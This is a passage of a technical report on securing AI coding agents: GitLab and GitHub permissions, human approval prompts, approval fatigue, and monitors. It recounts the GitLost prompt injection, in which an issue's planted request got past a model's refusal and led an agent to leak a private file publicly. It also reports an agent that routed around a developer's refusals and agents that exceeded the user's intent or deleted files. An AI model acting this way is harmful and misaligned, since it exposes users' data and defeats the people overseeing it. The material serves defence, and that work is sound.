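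A stronger model might follow fewer planted instructions, so the figure of 38 is weak evidence about current agents. The leaks in code review, however, come from a limit of the permissions themselves. In a separate test, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B leaked at the same 20 per cent rate under DelegateGuard.

The researchers also tried a monitor that scanned outgoing text and blocked anything containing the secret. In a test with scripted attacks, it stopped every leak but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks, which required the agent to send confidential material to someone entitled to see it. DelegateGuard's results depended on careful grants. When the researchers added one external address to the grants for convenience, 30 of 45 scripted attacks succeeded.

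Another approach is to check the values in a tool call. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined three agent toolkits: LangChain (with LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and Stripe's payment toolkit. By default, these toolkits control which tools an agent can use but don't check whether the values it supplies are authorised. An agent with a payment tool could therefore send money to any correctly formatted account number. Mellafe Zuvic's alternative, ScopeGate, compares the values with a list the operator wrote in advance. In one test, a model revised its attack after each refusal, and ScopeGate blocked all 29 of its unauthorised calls.

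GitLab already does something similar when it checks which project a request concerns. But while an attacker redirecting a payment has to change the account number, the attacker in Ana's project needs no suspicious value, because the agent is allowed to read C and is supposed to reply on the issue in A.

### Checking where an instruction came from

An access check could also consider who wrote the text the agent has read. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of record in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. A delegation graph shows who holds authority and who passed it to whom. A provenance graph shows where information came from and where it can go. They argue that the system should consult both at every tool call. Composite identity covers only delegation. GitLab can identify Ana as the user the agent is working for, but its access check does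 not trace the request to read C back to the stranger's issue.

GitHub has built part of such a check for its Agentic Workflows, which run an AI agent inside GitHub's automation system. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that grades issues, comments and pull requests by their authors' relationship to the project and by whether a maintainer has endorsed them. The filter removes anything below a chosen level before the agent sees it. In public repositories, the default setting admits text from owners, members and collaborators but excludes most text from strangers. Private repositories have no automatic filter. The public default would have kept the bug report in A from reaching Ana's agent.

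Until March 2026, public repositories did not get this default if the workflow authenticated through a GitHub App, according to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026). The filter also conflicts with some of the work agents are meant to do. An agent that sorts public bug reports has to read them, so GitHub suggests a lower level for such workflows. A maintainer can instead endorse a single issue with a label, but this brings back the problem of text the maintainer did not notice.

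GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter cannot prevent leaks between repositories, because it controls only what the agent reads. The underlying method, decentralised information flow control, can also restrict what the agent writes. It attaches secrecy labels to both the agent and the data, and allows a write only if

*labels of the agent* ⊆ *labels of the destination*

that is, if the destination has every secrecy label the agent has. To read C, an agent must have a label for C. A public issue has no such label, so the system would refuse the agent's comment there, whoever had asked for it. GitHub's workflows record these labels but do not yet enforce the rule. Enforcing it would also prevent Ana from asking an agent to consult C and then answer a question in A, unless the system offered some way to approve the release.

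### GitLost

In July 2026, the security company Noma published Sasi Levi's *GitLost*, which describes an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows that closely resembles the one in Ana's project. The workflow started when a person or program assigned an issue. The agent then read the issue's title and body. It could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones, and reply with a comment. Noma wrote an issue that looked like a routine message from a sales executive. One of its questions was about the contents of a file in a private repository. The agent fetched the file and posted its contents in a public comment.

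The model refused the hidden request when it appeared alone. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), adding one connecting word made the request pass as a continuation of the existing task. The workflow file reproduced in mcp.directory's *GitLost* lists the model as Claude Opus 4.6, which had resisted all 6,000 attempts in the email challenge Willison described. Expert Insights attributes the run to GitHub Copilot.

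Noma ran the test on its own repositories, and GitHub's defaults would not have exposed the private file. According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, an agent can normally read only the current repository and public ones, and needs an additional credential to read other private repositories. Noma had supplied one, so several developers objected that it had demonstrated its own misconfiguration and not a flaw in GitHub. mcp.directory replies that a demonstration has to create the conditions it tests, and that a single credential for the whole organisation is tempting because it is convenient. The test shows that this configuration is dangerous, but not how many organisations use it.

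Levi, quoted in *GitLost flaw lets attackers trick GitHub AI agent into leaking private repos*, attributes the problem to a mismatch between where the agent has permissions and where its input comes from. mcp.directory reports that GitHub's author filter was active during the test but does not explain why the issue got through. Noma may have opened the issue from an account that belonged to the project, in which case the filter would have treated the text as trusted.

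#### If the agent had used a composite identity

A commenter quoted by mcp.directory proposed that an agent should never have permissions that the person interacting with it lacks. Composite identity follows this principle, but its effect on GitLost depends on which person GitHub had linked to the agent. The table covers the case where the agent's own account could read the private repository, as it could in Noma's test.

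| Human linked to the agent | Can this person read the private repository? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger who wrote the issue | No | GitHub refuses the read, and nothing private leaks |
| A maintainer who assigned the issue | Yes | GitHub allows the read, and the file leaks as before |

GitLab would link the agent to the maintainer, because it links agents to whoever starts the run. A stranger could not start a run on GitLab, since that requires at least the Developer role. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* states that, by default, only people with write access or higher can start an agentic workflow. Both restrictions make it more likely that the linked human has access to private code.

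Linking the agent to the issue's author would have stopped the leak, but it would also make the agent much less useful. The stranger cannot change the project's code, so an agent limited to the stranger's permissions could not fix the bug they reported. Issues also collect comments from many people. To be safe, the platform would have to limit the agent to the permissions that all of these people share, so one comment from a member of the public would leave it with access only to public material.

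The agent might also have no human to link to. Levi writes that a GitHub automation assigned the issue, but according to mcp.directory, the researchers assigned it themselves. GitLab's original rule would have denied an unlinked agent all access, but its newer rule for scheduled runs would let the agent read the private project if its service account belonged to that project.

GitHub has treated the problem as a configuration issue. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported on 8 July that GitHub had neither changed the code nor added the documentation warning that Noma had proposed. Forkast later reported that GitHub had updated the documentation to describe the dangerous configuration but had not issued a security advisory.

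### GitLab's controls in each mode

GitLab lists the controls on its own agents in each mode as follows:

| Control | Flows on a runner | Agents in an editor or at the command line | Chat in the web interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Composite | Human user | Human user |
| Human approval | None | For terminal commands and writes to GitLab | For writes to GitLab |
| Sandbox | Isolated virtual machine and sandbox | None | None |
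| Network controls | Configurable lists of allowed and blocked addresses | None | None |
| Limits on tools | In each flow definition | In each flow definition | In each flow definition |
| Limits on files | Sandbox paths, project blocklists and files that git tracks | Project blocklists and files that git tracks | Project blocklists |
| Cleaning of tool output | On the server | On the server | On the server |
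| Prompt injection detection | On the server, by HiddenLayer | On the server, by HiddenLayer | On the server, by HiddenLayer |
| Removal of detected secrets | By Gitleaks, before data leaves the runner | By Gitleaks, before data leaves the user's computer | None |

No mode combines a composite identity with human approval. If Ana uses chat, the agent has all of her permissions, so it can reach B as well as A and C.

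Some of the other controls are weaker than they may appear in the table. On GitLab.com, prompt injection detection only logs suspicious text by default, though a group's owner can set it to block. Gitleaks looks for credentials such as access tokens, so it would not flag ordinary source code from C.

#### Runs without a human

A flow that starts on a schedule has no triggering user, so GitLab's original rule would deny it all access. In 2025, GitLab said it was considering linking autonomous agents to other principals, but it later created an exception instead. GitLab's *Enable SAs to run system-triggered Duo flows without composite identity* describes an experimental version of this exception, in which the service account acts alone. The account must be active, belong to the project, and be specific to a group or project. Its token expires after an hour and has a narrower set of scopes.

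These conditions limit which accounts can run alone, but no human's permissions narrow those accounts' access. GitLab says that scheduled flows now run under a dedicated service account, and that only the account's role limits what the flows can do. If such an account were a member of A, C and D, a scheduled run could read D, which Ana's run could not. A nightly flow that sorts new issues could then read D if a stranger wrote an issue instructing it to.

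Scheduled runs also weaken the rule against approving one's own work. The service account is both the author and the committer of any change, so the rule doesn't stop any human from approving it, including the person who designed the scheduled task.

#### Access that grows with each project

All projects in a group that use the same flow share one service account, so adding the flow to one project can expand what runs in another can access. Suppose the maintainer of a new private project, E, adds the flow that Ana uses in A. If Ana has access to E, her runs in A can now read it, even though nobody has changed A's settings. A prompt injection in a stranger's issue in A could then expose E as well.

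A run can reach the most projects when an owner of the top-level group starts it, because an owner can open every project in the group. GitLab adds the accounts for its built-in flows to every project where those flows are turned on, so the run could reach most of the group's projects.

#### Two tokens in one run

An agent run on a GitLab runner uses more than one credential. GitLab sends the composite token to its AI Gateway, the service that connects agents to language models, and limits this token to two scopes for AI workflows and MCP. The build job has a separate job token with its own restrictions, so an owner who checks only the composite token does not learn everything a command on the runner could do.

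Exchanging one token for another can also lose the link to the human. GitLab's *Fix composite identity support for dependency proxy access* describes such a fault in the dependency proxy, which stores copies of software images that build jobs need. The agent exchanged its composite token for a short-lived download token that identified the service account but not the human. When the agent used the new token, GitLab found no valid composite identity and refused the download, even if both the human and the service account should have had access.

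This fault blocked legitimate work but gave nobody extra access, because GitLab denies a request when the link to the human user is missing. If it had fallen back on the service account's own permissions, the agent could have had more access than its user. GitLab fixed the fault by adding the human's ID to the short-lived token and restoring the link when the agent uses the token. It also backported the fix to version 18.10.

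The agent's half of the check also failed, because GitLab adds service accounts to projects but not to the group that owns the proxy. GitLab now lets a linked AI service account pass that half without belonging to the group and relies on the human's membership, so access to the proxy is limited mainly by the human's permissions.

Background jobs pose a similar difficulty because each can carry only one identity. If someone asks two AI reviewers to examine a change, GitLab's developers must link the right service account just before each job starts.

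#### Requests missing from the audit events

An investigator cannot rely on a single record to determine whether the agent read project C. The project's member list shows that the service account could have opened it, but not whether it did. The session list shows who started each run, but GitLab deletes sessions at the end of the retention period.

GitLab's audit events record the method and address of each request that the agent makes through the REST API, but not requests through the GraphQL API or git operations such as cloning a repository. If the agent cloned C and then posted a comment through the REST API, the events would show the comment but not the clone. The investigator would have to look for the clone in the job's log, which lists the commands that ran. The events appear only in the log for the whole installation, so the owner of a single project would not see them.

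### Several credentials on one machine

A coding agent in an editor can often use several credentials. Suppose Ana's computer has a GitLab token, an SSH key for a customer's server and a key to her company's cloud storage. Each service checks only its own credential. If *R*₁, *R*₂ and *R*₃ are the sets of resources that the three credentials open, the agent can reach

*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ *R*₃

which is everything in any of the sets. Adding a party to a composite identity can only reduce the agent's access or leave it unchanged, because every party must have permission. Adding a credential to Ana's computer can only increase the agent's access or leave it unchanged, because any one of them is enough. The same applies to a composite token if the agent can use other credentials on the runner. The token limits the requests made with it, but not those made with another credential.

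An injected instruction can also combine the agent's credentials. The agent might read a customer list from cloud storage and post it in a GitLab comment. Each service receives an authorised request, but neither receives both.

Tymshare's engineers had a version of this problem with the compiler. They first added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use for a request. But some programs soon needed more than two, and some forms of authority in the system did not involve files. Hardy concluded that programs should receive capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and carry permission to use it. To receive debugging output, a user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user who could not write to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

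For a coding agent, this would mean access only to the files and issues a task requires, much as with DelegateGuard's grants. An agent that runs commands under Ana's account has no such limit, because any command can use any credential her account can read. GitLab's editor agent at least needs her approval, which gives her a chance to notice a connection that neither service can detect.

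## What human approval of tool calls achieves

Suppose Ana runs the agent in her editor, and a stranger has written instructions in an issue for it to copy private code from project C into a public comment. GitLab's access check allows the agent to read the code and post the comment. An approval gate pauses the agent before it posts, and Ana may see that the comment has nothing to do with what she asked for. How well this protects her depends on what the approval request shows and how closely she reads it.

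### GitLab's approval settings

Before version 19.1, according to GitLab, administrators had no way to choose which of an agent's tools needed human approval. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes the settings that now let them choose, which are still in beta. Each tool has one of three modes:

| Mode | What happens when the agent needs the tool |
|---|---|
| Always allow | The tool runs without a prompt |
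| Always ask | The agent pauses until the user approves or rejects the call |
| Always deny | The agent cannot see or use the tool |

By default, GitLab runs read-only tools without asking for approval and asks every time an agent calls a tool that writes or deletes. The owner of a top-level group can change this setting for each tool. A project maintainer can make the group's setting stricter but not looser.

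The defaults would let the agent read the file in C without asking Ana, so she would see nothing until it asked to post the comment. The approval card names the tool and describes the action, but GitLab does not mention any list of the files the agent has already read. If Ana rejects the request, the agent receives a rejection signal and may try another approach.

#### Where the settings have no effect

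GitLab does not enforce these rules for flows on runners, including its built-in flows for development and code review. Even "always deny" has no effect there. GitLab said in its 19.1 release notes that the settings covered flows, so some administrators may wrongly believe the settings protect them. People who write their own flows can add checkpoints where the run waits for approval, a feature listed in the 19.2 release notes, but these protect only the steps that the flow's author marked.

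The rules have had gaps in the editor and at the command line too. GitLab's bug report *Governance tool rules (Ai::ToolRule) are not applied to Duo Agent Platform* describes sessions where an administrator's rules had no effect. Users still saw prompts, but the program on their computer could in principle pre-approve a tool that the administrator had set to "ask". GitLab has written a fix but leaves it off by default. In early December 2026, its release plan, *duo_workflow_local_tool_governance*, still listed an unsolved problem that could let a tool run despite an "ask" rule.

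Another gap involves GitLab's own MCP server, which offers 20 capabilities that agents can also use directly. GitLab found that when an administrator denied one of them, the agent could still use it through the server. The fix is also off by default.

GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (July 2026) recommended that people review unattended work either before an action, using these approval settings, or immediately afterwards, using an audit trail. But people cannot use the settings to review actions beforehand in the built-in flows on runners. They can still reject the resulting merge request, but by then the agent may have read private files and posted comments.

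### Approving a run, a plan or a single call

GitLab's settings apply to single tool calls, but a person can also approve a plan or a whole run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys what people are asked to approve in existing products and how they can respond. LangChain, for example, lets a reviewer edit the values in a call before approving it, and the coding agent Devin lets users comment on its plan. A person who gives approval at a later stage can know more about what the agent will do.

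| What the person approves | What they can judge | What may still be unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A run, before it starts | The task and the tools the agent may use | Which files the agent will read and which calls it will make |
| A plan, before the agent carries it out | The intended steps | Whether the agent will keep to them after reading new text |
| A single call, just before it happens | The action itself | How earlier steps led to it |

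Ana could approve a sensible plan to investigate a bug before the agent has opened the stranger's issue. GitLab can't use her approval to judge the instruction hidden in that issue. If the agent has already read the issue, the plan may include the attacker's step as if it were a normal part of the investigation.

Under GitLab's *UX Proposal*, "always ask" would mean that users approve each call in chat, but approve a flow's whole run before it starts. In a related GitLab design, users would not have to approve the run if the administrator had set all the flow's tools to "always allow". Approving a run in advance is more convenient for unattended work, but one approval then covers calls that nobody has seen.

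Whoever starts a flow also accepts code that other people have put in its configuration. GitLab's *Configure flow execution* explains that a project can define setup commands, which run before the sandbox starts and with the credentials of the user who triggered the flow. If a colleague changed those commands on the main branch and Ana then started a flow, the changed commands would run with her token.

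Developers rely on more than approval prompts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the same company as the researchers. The developers set limits before a run, planned the work with the agent, watched it as it worked, and reviewed the result. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, but tests that check whether a feature works will not reveal that the agent leaked a secret while building it.

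### An experiment with four approval screens

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the information on an approval screen matters. In its example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains an injected instruction, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a report. It then asks to send the report to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

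Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because the action breaks the user's rule only in combination with earlier steps. They compared it with local violations, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, which a reviewer can recognise from the request alone. The leak from Ana's project C is also cumulative, because posting a comment is harmless in itself.

They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces:

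- A conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- An action-grounded prompt added the exact values in the tool call.
- A chronological log also added the user's original instructions and every earlier step in order.
- The Cumulative Consent Ledger contained the same facts as the log but connected the relevant ones. In the invoice example, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor.

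The ledger linked its statement to the recorded steps so the reviewer could check it, but did not indicate whether the action broke the user's rule. Each volunteer decided on six unsafe and six legitimate requests, for 960 decisions in all.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
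| Action-grounded prompt | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

People who saw the conventional prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests. With the ledger, they approved fewer than a quarter but also rejected more legitimate work.

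Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the conventional prompt and the log, and by another 8.3 points between the log and the ledger. The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so only the second drop shows the effect of organising them better, and it could be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, Hossain and colleagues estimated that drop at 7.9 points, with a 95 per cent credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

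The ledger did not help in the most complex cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

#### How far the results apply to coding

The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. None involved software development, and the volunteers were not reviewing their own work. A developer might recognise a dangerous command more easily than a volunteer recognises a misused invoice. But a short command can start a long program whose effects the approval prompt doesn't show.

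Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which must be far more than most developers encounter. If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did with the ledger, they would refuse about 187 legitimate requests for every unsafe one they stopped. In practice they would probably refuse less often, and might then approve more of the unsafe requests too.

The fuller screens also take longer to read. At the median times in the table, 100 requests would take about 27 minutes with the conventional prompt and 55 minutes with the ledger. Participants rated the ledger as more demanding, giving it 43.0 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 27.3 for the conventional prompt.

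#### Repeated requests

An agent that fails to get approval can ask again, perhaps for a slightly different action. If a reviewer approves each unsafe request with probability *p*, the chance that they approve at least one of *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

For five requests, this gives about 75 per cent (1 − 0.758⁵) at the ledger's rate of 24.2 per cent, and about 98 per cent at the conventional prompt's rate of 55.0 per cent.

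The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but Hossain and colleagues did not test repeated attempts at the same action. A person who has just refused a suspicious request may examine the next one more closely, while a tired person may approve it to get on with the work. Also, if some reviewers almost never approve unsafe requests and others often do, the average chance of at least one approval is lower than 75 per cent, because the careful reviewers keep refusing.

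Agents do look for other routes after a refusal. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. A reject button does not specify how much the person is refusing. Salerno and colleagues point out that someone who denies access to a password file might mean only that file, or might mean that the agent should not do anything that requires the password.

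#### The automated gate

Hossain and colleagues also tested whether software could block unsafe actions without a person. The monitor behind the ledger records each tool call and keeps a history of where every file came from. When the agent creates a file from several inputs, the new file inherits the history of all of them:

*history of the new file* ⊇ *history of input 1* ∪ … ∪ *history of input k*

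A report made from raw invoice rows therefore keeps those rows in its history, whatever the agent names the file. This history resembles the secrecy labels that GitHub's workflows record but do not yet enforce. Before an important action, the monitor compares the file's history with the user's restriction and classifies the action as allowed, a violation, or unknown because evidence is missing. The gate blocks violations and unknowns.

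The tests used two small open models, each with 120 attacked runs and 120 ordinary ones. When the gate was off, the test software approved every tool call.

| Model | Gate | Runs in which an unsafe action was carried out | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Off | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 104 of 120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | On | 6 of 120 (5.0%) | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 58 of 120 (48.3%) | 110 of 120 |
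| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 of 120 (5.8%) | 106 of 120 |

The gate prevented most of the harm, but each model completed four fewer ordinary tasks. Hossain and colleagues compared the gate with automatic approval and used different tests for the volunteers, so these figures do not show that it outperforms human reviewers.

The gate works only if the user has stated a restriction and the monitor sees everything the agent does. In a separate test, the full monitor caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but it caught 30 without the user's restriction. When part of the record was missing, the gate blocked so many uncertain actions that the agents completed only 76.7 per cent of ordinary tasks. Attacks adapted to the monitor raised the number of runs with an unsafe action from 6 to 12.

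A complete record is harder to obtain for coding tasks. One command can start a build script that reads and writes hundreds of files, but the harness records only the command. A developer's request to fix a bug also rarely includes a clear restriction like "summary totals only".

### Approval fatigue

The volunteers made only 12 decisions in about 20 minutes. Developers may face hundreds of requests, nearly all of them harmless, and many stop reading them closely, a problem called approval fatigue.

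Salerno and colleagues followed their 18 interviews with a survey of 115 software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said "I stopped caring" because the requests were so similar. Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something.

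In the survey, 76.6 per cent of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 per cent said the same of unexpected requests. This scrutiny should help against accidents, but it is less useful when an attacker presents a command as a routine setup step, as Liu and colleagues did in their poisoned rule files, because the request will then seem to fit the task.

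Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93 per cent approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code. This is consistent with approval fatigue but does not prove it, because a careful reviewer would also approve almost every request if almost all of them were legitimate. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, who were seeing the requests for the first time, approved 91.7 per cent of the legitimate ones with the conventional prompt.

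Developers' accounts of their own habits are more direct evidence. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type without close review. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61 per cent. Careful code review is therefore a weak predictor of how someone will handle a request to read a secret or run a command, and those actions may leave no trace in the code.

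Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with coding agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Developers who gave agents more independence also tended to check the agents' requests less.

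Both surveys rely on volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, and neither sample represents all developers. People may remember being more careful than they were. The responses also can't show how many of the unchecked requests were dangerous.

Records of code review avoid the problem of self-reporting. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that approval rose and scrutiny declined over 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten. But reviewing a finished change differs from approving a tool call, and approval can also rise because agents improve or because reviewers learn which changes are safe.

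### What reports of damaged files reveal

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described weaknesses that nobody had yet shown to cause damage. Zhong and colleagues classified 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then checked its labels.

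User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. Some reports fell into both groups.

In the 80 cases, people had switched approval prompts off, so there was no dangerous prompt for them to overlook. Zhong and colleagues attribute this choice to the burden of answering hundreds of requests in a session. An approval system can therefore fail by requesting approval so often that people switch it off.

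Closer attention would not have helped in the 31 cases where the prompt was uninformative. A request to run a project's setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The ledger's volunteers had an accurate record of earlier steps, but a developer looking at this prompt may have no way to predict what the script will do.

Prompt injection was a cause in only 21 of the 290 reports. In 130, the model took a wrong action with no attacker involved, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. Approval could prevent both kinds of harm, but attacks can be harder to catch than accidents because an attacker can choose an action that looks reasonable to the person who has to approve it.

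The 105 reported cases cannot be used to estimate how often human approval succeeds or fails. Few people file a report when a developer refuses a destructive command, because nothing happens. The collection also includes flaws that security researchers went looking for.

### Approval as the main defence

The best argument for human approval is that the user knows what they wanted. If the prompt shows her enough, Ana can tell her own request from a stranger's, which GitLab's access check cannot do. Even with the conventional prompt, volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study stopped 45 per cent of unsafe requests that automatic approval would have let through. Approval also doesn't require anyone to list every forbidden action in advance.

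GitLab also argues that someone remains responsible for the code, whoever or whatever wrote it. It logs every approval decision, so an investigator can find out who allowed an action. But the log does not show that the person understood the request. If they saw only a tool's name and a vague description, holding them responsible would not make the next decision safer.

Approval is much weaker as the only barrier against an attacker. With the best display in the experiment, people still approved almost a quarter of unsafe requests, even though they had little time to grow tired. The action shown on the screen can also differ from the one the harness executes. GitLab does not enforce its approval settings on runners, where often nobody is present to approve a request.

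A person's attention would be more useful if the harness asked for approval less often and for better reasons. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should block clear violations, send uncertain cases to a person, and state what evidence is missing. Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval prompts say whether an action can be undone. Standing permissions and a second model can also reduce the number of approval prompts, but each introduces its own errors.

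Zhong and colleagues propose that people review the effects of commands instead of the commands. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the temporary area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents with YoloFS succeeded as often as without it and needed fewer decisions from the user.

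Reading a secret or sending a message can't be undone in this way, so YoloFS still asks before the agent opens sensitive files. Decisions about these actions most need careful review. Yet among the seven types of action in Wu and colleagues' survey, developers were most likely to approve access to the internet, outside services and connected tools without close review, and 36 per cent said they often did so.

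## Approval by standing rules and by a second model

Developers who tire of approval prompts can reduce their number without switching them off. They can turn an earlier decision into a standing rule for later calls, which assumes that those calls will be as safe as the one they had in mind. Or they can let a second model judge each call in their place, which assumes that the model can tell what they meant to allow and that an attacker can't mislead it.

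### Reusable grants with limits

The usual standing rule comes from the "Always Allow" button, which approves every later use of a tool. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent search files for pricing data. The same permission later lets the agent search the user's whole home directory. Rules that people write themselves can be just as broad. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule for shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost any command.

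ConLeash, the system that Li and colleagues published in May 2026, sits between an agent and its MCP servers and offers narrower grants. It describes each call by four properties:

*φ* = (source, destination, sensitivity, effects)

These are where the call reads from, where its output goes, whether it handles sensitive data, and what it does, such as reading or deleting. ConLeash permits a new call *φ* without a prompt if the user has already approved some *φ*′ for which

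*φ* ⊑ *φ*′

which means that the new call is no broader than the approved one in any of the four properties. If the user has approved reading files in a sales folder, another read there goes ahead, but a deletion there or a read elsewhere brings a new prompt. A language model assigns the properties and an ordinary program compares them, so a wrong label can still lead to a wrong decision.

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash with 16 people on nine tasks that involved files, terminal commands and messages. Before the test, 13 of them said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. On six of the tasks, Li and colleagues compared ConLeash with ordinary tool-level buttons. Participants granted lasting permission in 46.3 per cent of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 per cent with the ordinary buttons. ConLeash permitted 41.9 per cent of tool calls under bounded grants that participants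 had already given.

In the other three tasks, participants wrote prohibitions that no later grant could override, such as never sending a certain tax form to anyone. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions. The remaining three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague to enforce.

The 41.9 per cent figure counts prompts saved and does not measure harm prevented. To test detection, Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, in which 291 of 1,435 calls went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash flagged 278 of these, tool-level "Always Allow" flagged none, and Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a reviewing model, flagged six. The comparison favours ConLeash because its own definition of a boundary determined which calls counted. A call can also cross such a boundary without doing harm. However, auto mode approved one call that deleted a folder in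 a project the user had not mentioned.

Bounded grants limit what an injected instruction can do, but they don't detect it. If Ana had given the agent lasting permission to read project C and to comment on project A, a grant would have covered each step of the leak. ConLeash also tracks sensitive data between steps, even if the data is compressed, so a rule against publishing code from C might still stop the comment. Li and colleagues studied agents that drift beyond what the user intended, but did not test attackers who try to evade this tracking.

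### Rules written before the agent starts

ConLeash builds its grants from decisions about real calls. People can also write rules in advance, and in August 2026 Yan tested whether this protects them better (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). Participants who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

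Yan analysed the results of 113 participants in three groups. The first group approved or refused each action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
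|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest excessive actions. Their adjusted blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points below that of people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points below that of automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

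The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to the participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules sent 199 excessive actions to the participants, who approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked only excessive actions, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask".

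People who had written rules approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, while people who were asked about every action approved only 40.3 per cent. The reason for this difference is less clear. Perhaps having set a rule made people feel protected, but Yan did not ask for their reasons. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended. The result was similar without them, but only 16 people then remained in the group.

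The table gives little evidence of how well a model reviews actions by itself. In the automated group, the model passed all seven excessive actions to the participants, so people made every decision counted in the 53.9 per cent.

#### What carries over to prompt injection

Yan's study had no attacker. The assistant exceeded its task on its own initiative, and the prompts described its actions accurately. An attacker could choose an action that looks like part of the task, and developers may judge technical risks better than Yan's participants, so these rates can't predict how often an attack on a coding agent would succeed.

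A "never" rule blocks an action whether a model's mistake or a stranger's text caused it, and nobody has to notice the problem. An "ask" rule leaves the decision to a later approval prompt, with all the weaknesses of human approval. But a "never" rule is practical only for actions the agent doesn't need. Ana's agent has to post comments to do its job, so a rule against posting would stop its legitimate work as well as the leak.

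### Claude Code's auto mode

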